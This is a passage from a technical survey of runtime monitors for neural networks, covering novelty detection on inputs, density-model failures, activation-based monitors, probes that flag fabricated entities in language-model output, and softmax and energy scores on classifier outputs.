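Setting a separate limit for each condition ignores how the conditions interact. The drone is allowed to fly at 10 m/s and at a height of 20 metres, but if it does both, the ground moves through the image 2.5 times as fast as it would at the same speed at 50 metres, and the blur is worse. EASA's definition lets the range of one condition depend on another, but someone has to know how. Christensen and colleagues instead derive the permitted combinations of conditions from recorded data.

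Their method places a smooth bump on every recorded condition xᵢ, using a form of the Gaussian kernel from the West Virginia novelty detector. The height of the bump at a new condition x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

where the matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bump. The method calculates this width from the distances between neighbouring recordings. The bumps then combine into one score:

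α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)).

If two recordings contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The monitor accepts x if the score reaches the threshold. If the developer also has examples of forbidden conditions, the method narrows the bumps that contribute most at those points until the score there is low enough.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an AI-based system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They used 622,110 recorded states for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. The true limits were known, so they could check the monitor's decisions on a million test conditions. Half of these were spread evenly over ranges slightly wider than those permitted, and the other half lay close to recorded states.

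More than 99% of the conditions that the monitor accepted were inside the true domain. Accepting everything would have given 79% in the vertical test and 74% in the horizontal one. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of familiar conditions, the monitor accepted only 59% of the permitted conditions in the vertical test and 46% in the horizontal one. The 10% limit weights conditions by how often they occurred in the recordings, which left out large parts of the permitted domain.

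The baseline was the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the recordings. In a further vertical test, Christensen and colleagues declared one region forbidden and left its recordings out of the permitted data. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from this region, because it fills gaps between recordings. The bump method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it also had examples of forbidden conditions. But the hull is a weak baseline. On two-dimensional synthetic domains, the bump method only roughly matched the strongest of six alternatives, which included nearest-neighbour distance and older density estimates.

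The test conditions also came from the same sources as the recordings, so the results don't show how the method performs when conditions change between development and operation. Because the method learns where data are common, it treats a dangerous condition that appears in the recordings as permitted.

### One-class networks

Flight conditions can be described by a few numbers, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528. Image detectors therefore usually learn a more compact description first. Christensen and colleagues left out neural detectors because a learned detector needs its own training, safety argument and operational design domain. Supporters of neural detectors accept this extra work because hand-picked properties such as brightness carry little information about what an image shows.

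Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, adapted support vector data description, the sphere method that the West Virginia group used. In their version, called Deep SVDD, a neural network φ learns the mapping into the space where the sphere lies. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the training. The developer first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. The average code of the normal training data becomes the centre c. The developer then discards the decoder and trains the encoder's weights W to

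minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

The first sum pulls the codes of all n training inputs towards the centre. The second runs over the layers l and keeps the weights small. In operation, the score is the squared distance from the centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖².

This training has an easy but useless solution. If the network maps every input to c, the first sum is zero, and so is the score of every abnormal input. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing this collapse a recurring question. According to *One-Class Classification* (2021), Ruff and colleagues kept the centre fixed, removed the constant terms (biases) from the network and advised against activation functions with an upper and lower bound. A bias makes collapse easy because a layer with zero weights outputs its bias whatever the input is.

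Deep SVDD in this form assumes that all training data are normal. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) describes a "soft-boundary" version for contaminated data, which also learns a radius R and minimises the average of ν·R² + max(0, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖² − R²). For a given network, the best radius leaves a fraction of about ν of the training data outside the sphere, so ν = 0.05 tolerates roughly 5% bad examples.

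A sphere can also fit the codes badly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Deep SVDD pulls codes towards the centre without spreading them evenly, which leaves large empty spaces inside the sphere. Suppose all normal codes lie on a line from (−5, 0) to (5, 0), with the centre at (0, 0). An abnormal input with the code (0, 4) scores 16, while a normal input at the end of the line scores 25, so any threshold that flags the abnormal input also flags the normal one.

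Ruff and colleagues tested their method on small benchmark images and on stop signs altered to fool a network. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) applies the same method to radar signals and uses separate data to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder can also serve as the detector itself, without a sphere. If g is the encoder and h the decoder, the score is the reconstruction error

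s(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖².

The autoencoder has to exploit regularities in the training data because its code is much shorter than the input, so it should be bad at reconstructing inputs that lack those regularities.

A toy example shows how this works and how it can fail. The training data are pairs of equal numbers between 0 and 10, such as (3, 3). The encoder stores the average of the two numbers, and the decoder writes it twice. For (3, 5), the code is 4, the reconstruction is (4, 4) and the score is 1 + 1 = 2, so the detector can flag the pair. But (100, 100) is reconstructed exactly and scores 0, although it is far from all the training data. A detector that also checked the code would flag this pair, because 100 is outside the range of codes seen in training.

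Schotschneider and colleagues cite an autoencoder by Asad and colleagues that monitors both the reconstruction error and the distribution of codes, and they report that it detected OOD inputs effectively in three sets of simple images. Ferreira and colleagues mention autoencoders that detected unexpected conditions, such as changes in the weather, to anticipate misbehaviour of a simulated car. They expect autoencoders to detect changes of content more often than simple image statistics do. They also warn that the autoencoder and the monitored network may learn different features from the same data, so the autoencoder may reconstruct an image well even though the monitored network cannot handle it.

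### Density models and the failure of 2018

A density model estimates how concentrated the training data are around any possible input x. It expresses this as a likelihood p(x), and a monitor can use the score

s(x) = −log p(x).

Estimating the density of the training data and flagging inputs from low-density regions seems the most principled way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. By 2018, neural networks could model the density of whole images and generate convincing new ones.

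Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a network that turns an image x into a list z of the same length through a reversible function f. The training makes z resemble random draws from a bell curve. The likelihood follows from

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues report results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

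| Glow trained on | Its own kind of test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

In both cases the foreign images were more likely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A monitor that rejects unlikely images would accept the house numbers more readily than the animals and vehicles it was built to accept, so its AUROC would be below 0.5.

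Glow also gave house numbers a higher likelihood after training on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two other types of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem, and Choi and Jang found it independently with Glow in the same year. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

### Why foreign images can be more likely

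Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the spread of the data. The same problem occurs in a much simpler model, where each of 3,072 values independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood is then −½ Σxⱼ² plus a constant. For data from the model itself, the sum of squares is about 3,072. For foreign data with the same mean but half the standard deviation, it is about 768, so their log-likelihood is higher by about (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152.

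House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. The total variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a restricted version of Glow, in which the stretching term is the same for all images, Nalisnick and colleagues derived the approximate gap as

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ²,

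where σ² is the variance of the bell curve and α₁, α₂ and α₃ depend on the network's weights. The expression cannot be negative, whatever the weights are. The derivation relies on a rough approximation and does not cover the ordinary Glow model, but an experiment supports it. Fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

Another explanation is image complexity. A plain surface is easy to predict, because each pixel resembles its neighbours. The most likely inputs of all for the CIFAR-10 model were images of a single constant colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) corrects for this by subtracting the size L(x) of the compressed image file:

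s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Suppose the model needs 7,000 bits to encode an image of a house number and 10,000 for a photograph of a horse, while an ordinary compression program needs 8,000 and 13,000. Subtracting the program's count from the model's gives scores of −1,000 for the house number and −3,000 for the horse. The higher score correctly marks the house number as more abnormal.

Typicality explains why an input with a high likelihood can still be unfamiliar. In the bell-curve model, the most likely point is the one where all 3,072 values are zero, but random draws almost never come near it because their sum of squares is nearly always within about 240 of 3,072. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually low or unusually high, for example with the score s(x) = |−log p(x) − H|, where H is the average of −log p(x) on normal data. This test would catch the house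 numbers but miss an unfamiliar image with an ordinary likelihood. That is a real risk, since the gap in likelihood between ImageNet and CIFAR images was only modest.

### Other repairs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap hardly changed. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. Choi and Jang also trained several models, but they subtracted the variance of the log-likelihoods from the average, so disagreement between the models lowered the score. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reduced the problem in PixelCNN++ by showing the model examples of outliers during training. This requires the developer to guess what future outliers will look like, which novelty detection was supposed to avoid.

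These repairs show that density models can still be useful with a different score or different training. But researchers tested many of them on the same few datasets, including SVHN, a collection of house-number images. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports that SVHN's training and test images do not follow the same distribution. This mainly affects models trained on SVHN, so it doesn't explain away the original finding, which came from a model trained on CIFAR-10.

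### Gross departures and small changes

Input monitors work best when the whole image changes. Ferreira and colleagues rate conventional signal processing as good at detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather, and cite its use in finding water droplets in driving images. In the runway study, the image-property check caught every error under heavy electronic noise, but only because it rejected every image. It caught only about 16% of the errors under a medium frosted blur.

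Small changes that matter are much harder to detect. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise that shifts every value by 5 brightness levels may be barely visible, but the squared distance from the original is 150,528 × 25, or about 3.8 million. If a distant pedestrian, 20 pixels wide and 20 high, disappears into the background and each of the 1,200 values changes by 50 levels, the squared distance is 1,200 × 2,500, or 3 million. A detector based on this distance would rate the loss of the pedestrian as less abnormal than the noise. Learned features can do better, but only if they preserve the detail that matters.

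Even in a few dimensions, a region can be hard to reconstruct when data are scarce. Christensen and colleagues tried this in a synthetic test with five dimensions. With a fixed threshold and the standard bump widths, the overlap between the reconstructed region and the true one was at most 2.9% of the two regions' combined volume. Narrower bumps raised this to as much as 59%.

Better features cannot fully solve the problem of adversarial inputs, because the smallest change that alters an output depends on the particular network. Schotschneider and colleagues list one input monitor that takes the network into account. It measures how far an input can change before the network's output might change, a distance that is much shorter for adversarial inputs. But this calculation requires access to the network, so the monitor loses the independence that made input monitoring attractive. Ferreira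 and colleagues recommend independent input checks where the operational design domain is clearly defined and the network reliably makes no errors inside it. Elsewhere they prefer a monitor tailored to the network, because two networks trained on the same data can respond differently to the same new image, while an independent input monitor gives the same result for both.

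## The case for watching the network's internal activations

Researchers monitor activations to find out whether the network has processed anything like the current input before. Training makes a network respond to the differences that matter for its task and ignore many others, so a red car and a blue car should produce similar activations even though most of their pixels differ. Activation monitoring assumes, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) state explicitly in *Outside the Box*, that activations in layers near the output are similar for inputs of the same category and different for inputs of different categories. If that is true, unfamiliar activations are a more direct sign of trouble than unfamiliar pixels.

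Activations can also reveal silent data corruption, which consists of hardware errors that no input check can detect. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a method by Geissler and colleagues that summarises the distribution of activations by its quantiles and uses decision trees to recognise such errors in object detectors. Monitoring activations requires access to the inside of the network, which the supplier of a sealed product may not give. The developer also has to rebuild the monitor whenever the network is retrained, because the same unit may then respond to something else.

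### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each unit to a single bit: 1 if its value is above zero and 0 if the ReLU function has suppressed it. Their monitor works as follows:

1. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again.
2. For every image that the network classifies correctly, the monitor stores the pattern of ones and zeros under that category.
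3. In operation, the monitor compares the new pattern with those stored for the category that the network has just predicted.
4. It raises an alarm if every stored pattern differs from the new one in more than γ positions.

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. The patterns 10110 and 10010 differ only in the third position, so their distance is 1. If 10010 is the only stored pattern, the monitor flags 10110 when γ = 0 and accepts it when γ = 1.

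Raising the tolerance γ greatly increases the number of patterns that each stored pattern covers. In a layer of 40 units, one stored pattern covers only itself at γ = 0, 41 patterns at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested different values of γ on a network that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network got wrong | Share of the network's errors that the monitor flagged |
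|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | About 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | About 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | About 16% |

A looser monitor raises fewer alarms, and a larger share of them are justified, but it misses most of the errors. The same trade-off appeared with German traffic signs, where the monitor covered only the stop sign. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of flagged images that were errors rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. The developer can choose γ using labelled images kept out of training, but that choice suits operation only if the images seen in operation are similar to them.

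Storage was the main practical limit. The monitor stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, which saves space by merging the parts that patterns share. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per unit, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units. For larger layers, the developer can limit monitoring to the units that most affect the predicted category. In the last hidden layer, a unit's effect is the weight that connects it to that category's output. The traffic-sign monitor used a quarter of the layer's 84 units.

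According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, Olber and colleagues later removed this limit by storing the patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor, which compares a new pattern with many stored ones at once. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) extends the original method with proofs.

### Boxes around the recorded values

An on/off pattern treats activations of 0.01 and 10 as the same. Henzinger and colleagues kept more information by recording each unit's lowest and highest activation for each category. These ranges form a box with one dimension per unit, and the monitor flags any input whose activations fall outside the box for the predicted category.

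Suppose a layer has two units, and their recorded ranges for the category "car" are [0.2, 1.4] and [0, 0.9]. A new image that the network calls a car produces the activations (1.1, 1.2). The first value is within its range, but the second exceeds 0.9, so the monitor raises an alarm. A pattern monitor would accept this image. Both values are positive, so its pattern is 11, the same as that of the training image that set the upper limit of 0.9.

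A box can also accept too much. If half of the training cars produced activations near (0.3, 0.1) and the other half near (1.3, 0.8), a single box would accept (0.3, 0.8), which resembles neither group. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each category's activations into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. An input passes if its activations fall in any box for the predicted category.

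The test used networks trained on some of the categories in an image dataset and then shown all of them. Adding test images of the known categories to the data used to build the boxes eliminated the false alarms, as it had to, because the monitor accepts every correctly classified input it was built from. The larger boxes still often caught almost as many of the unknown categories as before. More normal data can therefore reduce false alarms with little loss of detection, at least on these small images.

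Boxes need very little memory. For a layer of 84 units, each box consists of 168 numbers, regardless of the number of training images. The pattern monitor exhausted 8 GB of memory on a layer of that size when it had to cover every unit. On the handwritten digits, the box monitor took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 images across four layers, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer.

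More precise shapes have not been worth the extra computation. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which also limit how each pair of units can vary together. Boxes in four layers caught more unknown digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, while some units vary much more than others. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes, partly because more complex shapes take more resources to store and query.

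A developer can loosen a box monitor in two simple ways. One is to enlarge the boxes, as Henzinger and colleagues did by 10% for traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per category. The other is to tolerate a few violations. In a method by Hashemi and colleagues, which the 2023 tutorial describes, each unit has a range around its average value, and the monitor raises an alarm only if more than a set number of units leave their ranges.

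Suppose each of 84 units leaves its range on 0.3% of normal inputs, independently of the others. At least one unit would then leave its range on about 22% of normal inputs, which would be an unusable false alarm rate, but more than two units would do so on only about 0.2%. Real units are not independent, so a developer would have to measure these rates on a calibration set.

### Distances between activations

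Patterns and boxes give a yes or no. A distance score instead measures how far the new activations lie from familiar ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average activations μ_c of each category c in the last hidden layer, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the units vary together within a category. If f(x) stands for the activations that x produces, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

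s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Σ⁻¹ matters because units are often correlated. Take two units with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, and each value is unremarkable for its own unit, so a box would normally accept both. But the score is about 1.1 for (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1), because the two units rarely move in opposite directions.

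Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes the input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which in their experiments made normal and abnormal inputs easier to separate. The second calculates a score in every layer and combines the scores in a weighted sum. They tested the full method on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the abnormal images. The density model Glow failed on this same pair of datasets.

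| Score | AUROC | House numbers caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| With the change to the input | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| With the change to the input and all layers | 0.991 | 96.4% |

The method assumes that the activations of each category follow a multidimensional bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption statistically and found that it did not hold for their network. They measured the distance to stored training examples instead. Each set of activations is first scaled to length 1, z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and the score is

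s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest of the stored training activations. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so a few odd training images near z cannot make an abnormal input look normal.

When set to accept 95% of normal images, the nearest-neighbour score missed an average of 29.15% of abnormal images across five test sets, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. However, the Mahalanobis distance missed fewer images in three of the five sets, including house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%). It missed 83.50% of the photographs of places, where the nearest-neighbour score missed 47.84%. A developer who doesn't know what abnormal inputs to expect can't tell from these results which score will work better.

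How the network was trained mattered more than the choice of score. Sun and colleagues also trained a network with a contrastive objective, which pulls the activations of each category together and pushes different categories apart. This lowered the average miss rate to 11.07% for nearest neighbours and 16.52% for a Mahalanobis-based method. Only developers who can still choose how to train the network have this option.

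The nearest-neighbour monitor also needs much more memory than the Mahalanobis monitor. For the CIFAR-10 network, with 512 units in the monitored layer and 50,000 training images, it stores 25.6 million numbers. The Mahalanobis monitor for a single layer stores about 267,000, and a box stores 1,024. Speed is less of a problem, since approximate search can find neighbours within milliseconds even in very large collections.

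### Which layer to watch

Monitors usually watch a layer near the output, where activations are supposed to represent whole objects rather than edges and textures. But a network trained to classify can discard details that don't help it distinguish the training categories, and those details may be what makes an input abnormal. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated abnormal images better than the final one. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, Yatbaz and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier layers were also better at revealing missed objects in networks that detect objects in laser scans.

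Watching several layers avoids having to choose one. Henzinger and colleagues accepted an input only if it passed in every watched layer. On handwritten digits, most of the alarms this added were justified. The last layer alone was good enough when the network had been trained on many of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, the combination did better than any single layer. Lee and colleagues combined layers with a weighted sum, which can give an unhelpful layer almost no weight. They fitted the weights with a classifier that needs both normal and abnormal examples, but they report that the method also performs well when tuned on normal data alone.

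### Monitors that learn new categories

A delivery robot that meets its first electric scooter should raise an alarm, but by the hundredth scooter the alarm is a nuisance. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, built a monitor that asks a person what the unfamiliar object is and learns from the answer. They replaced the yes-or-no test of the box with a distance. For a cluster with centre c and a box that extends rᵢ from the centre for unit i, the distance of the activations p is

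d(p) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ.

In the earlier example, if the centre is the middle of the box, (0.8, 0.45), the radii are 0.6 and 0.45. The activations (1.1, 1.2) then have a distance of 0.75/0.45, or about 1.67. The monitor initially raises an alarm when the distance is above 1, which is the edge of the box.

If the person says the network was right, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of its alarms are justified, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises the threshold for that category. If the network was wrong, the monitor saves the labelled image. After it has collected enough examples of a new category (about 300 for handwritten digits), the system retrains a copy of the network to recognise that category and extends the monitor to cover it. The copy supports the monitoring and does not replace the original network.

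Lukina and colleagues started with networks trained on roughly half of the categories in five image datasets. On handwritten digits, the monitor learned all five missing digits within a limit of 3,000 questions, and 81% of its alarms were justified, against 60% for fixed boxes and 71% for a threshold on the softmax probability. The monitor had the highest share of justified alarms on every dataset except traffic signs, where it scored 67% against 75% for the softmax threshold.

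These conditions were favourable because about half of the incoming images initially belonged to unknown categories and somebody was always available to answer. The adapted networks were also sometimes inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the adapted copy reached 54% accuracy, compared with 79% for a network trained on all ten categories from the start.

### Probes for fabricated statements

Language models need a different kind of activation monitor. A model that invents a court case is often responding to an ordinary question, and its activations may not be unusual. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, on labelled examples of true and fabricated statements. Unlike a novelty detector, the probe learns from examples of failures as well as normal cases.

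Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that check text while the model writes it. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token i, the probe takes the activations hᵢ from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ).

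The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. Its output pᵢ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabricated name, date, citation or similar detail. The researchers call these details entities, and chose them over whole claims because claims often cannot be checked until the sentence is finished.

To obtain labels, the researchers asked language models thousands of questions that call for long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger commercial model with web search, then marked the entities in each answer and looked for evidence. Entities without sufficient evidence counted as fabricated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The AUROC figures for long texts therefore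 partly measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong.

A fabricated entity often contains only one wrong token. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the last two digits. Part of the training objective therefore uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, and the tests also use that token's score as the entity's score.

The researchers compared two kinds of probe with three scores based on the model's output: its uncertainty about the next token, how improbable its chosen tokens were, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. The linear probe only reads activations, while the LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's layers. The table gives the AUROC for two Meta models.

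| Test | Model | Best output-based score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
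| Mathematical problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Probes have a clear advantage on long answers, where one text mixes true and invented details. But for the smaller model, a linear probe does slightly worse than the best output-based score on trivia and mathematics. The LoRA probe scores highest in every row, but it alters the model it monitors. Obeso and colleagues limited this side effect by penalising changes in the model's output during training. With that penalty, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was still 0.890.

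### How far the probes transfer

The probes were not trained on the medical questions or the mathematical problems. They performed no worse on the medical answers and detected wrong mathematical solutions fairly well, even though those solutions contain no names or dates to check. Probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on trivia, but probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below specialised probes on long answers. Short questions take much less work to label, but training on them is therefore not a good substitute for training on long answers.

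Probes also worked on text written by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on answers from the other four. The AUROC was usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the original argument for watching activations. If a second model can detect fabrications almost as well by reading the text, much of the signal is not specific to how the first model produced the text.

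*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of a separate observer model to check whether an answer is faithful to a source passage, so it needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. The probe itself takes less than half a millisecond, but most of the time is spent running the text through the observer model first.

Other recent results differ on where the signal is and how much it adds. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) finds it in the middle layers, far from the late layer that Obeso and colleagues used. That study trained probes at every layer of models with compressed weights, but it had only 400 answers per model and dataset, including 80 for testing. With so few test cases, small differences between layers may be due to chance.

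Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that probes are more accurate in *Detection Without Correction*. They studied seven models ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected fabrications better than a linear probe did, by as much as 0.157 AUROC. This fits the trivia result for Llama-3.1-8B but not the results on long answers, so probes' advantage seems to depend on the task and the model. None of these tests included a model larger than Llama-3.3-70B, which is far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

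According to Roy and colleagues, the probe's real advantage is that it can give a warning before the model has written any tokens. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also covers this early use, alongside probes that read the finished answer. An early warning leaves time to search for evidence or decline the question, but it doesn't provide a correction. When Roy and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction their probe associated with true statements, the fabrications persisted in all seven models.

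As a fallback, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and output "I don't know" as soon as any token's score exceeded a threshold. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but thresholds low enough to reduce fabrications meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. On long texts, their best probes caught only about 70% of fabricated entities at a 10% false alarm rate. They consider this too unreliable for practical use.

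## The case for watching the output

Supporters of watching the output point out that the rest of the system acts only on the output, so a strange image or activation does no harm if the network still gives the right answer. They add that the output already includes a measure of the network's uncertainty, which takes almost no computation to read. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, output monitors are practical because they need no access to the hidden layers or the training data. A company that buys a classifier without either can therefore still monitor it, provided the classifier reports its probabilities. The West Virginia validity index attached a similar measure of uncertainty to the outputs of a flight controller, but most later work concerns classifiers.

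### Softmax confidence and the energy score

The numbers that a classifier passes to the softmax function, one per category, are its logits. The simplest output monitor looks only at the largest softmax share. If f_c(x) is the logit of category c, the score is

s(x) = 1 − max_c e^(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)).

This score depends only on the differences between the logits. A classifier with two categories might produce the logits (10, 6) for one image and (5, 1) for another. The first category leads by 4 in both cases, so its share is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.982, and the score is the same even though the first image produced much larger logits.

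Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep this information by using a quantity called the energy as the score:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)).

The logarithm of the sum is about 10.02 for the first image and 5.02 for the second, so their energies are −10.02 and −5.02, and the second image counts as more abnormal. The logarithm of the largest softmax share equals the energy plus the largest logit, which comes to −0.02 for both images (−10.02 + 10 and −5.02 + 5). Familiar images tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels much of the signal.

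The same thing happened with real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 test image a top softmax share of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Liu, Owens and colleagues then compared the two scores on six sets of abnormal images. When each monitor was set to accept 95% of normal images, the softmax score missed 51.04% of the abnormal ones on average, and the energy score missed 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell slightly for house numbers and textures. Most of the improvement therefore appears at the low false alarm rates that a real system would use.

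Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar data. This is a common by-product of training, but the usual objective doesn't enforce it. That objective depends only on the softmax shares, so it gives the same loss to the outputs (10, 6) and (5, 1), even though they have different energies.

### High confidence far from the training data

The main objection to output monitoring is that networks are often confident when they are wrong. The digit classifiers, for example, labelled pictures of clothing as digits with a probability above 0.95. Schotschneider and colleagues call this its chief limitation and rate it below activation monitoring for detecting ordinary errors, OOD inputs and adversarial attacks.

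Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high confidence on inputs far from the training data is built into ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it cannot return to a region it has left, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and every other logit grows without limit, so the softmax share of its category approaches 1. The proof requires that no two categories have identical weights in that final region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

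Suppose the two logits in the last region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. The first leads by 0.2α − 1.

| α | Lead | Top softmax share | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 73% | −4.3 |
| 20 | 3 | 95% | −7.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 99.99% | −16.0 |

The energy score fails here too, because the most distant input has the lowest energy and so looks the most normal. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify such inputs.

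The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and multiplying an image by 50 would make it invalid. An experiment suggests that the problem still occurs with images. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they forced the results back into the valid range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images in all four datasets they tried.

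### Recalibration and training with outliers

One reply is to recalibrate the network. The usual method divides all logits by a temperature T. The developer chooses T on held-out data so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. With T = 2, the logits (10, 6) become (5, 3), and the top probability falls from 0.982 to 0.881.

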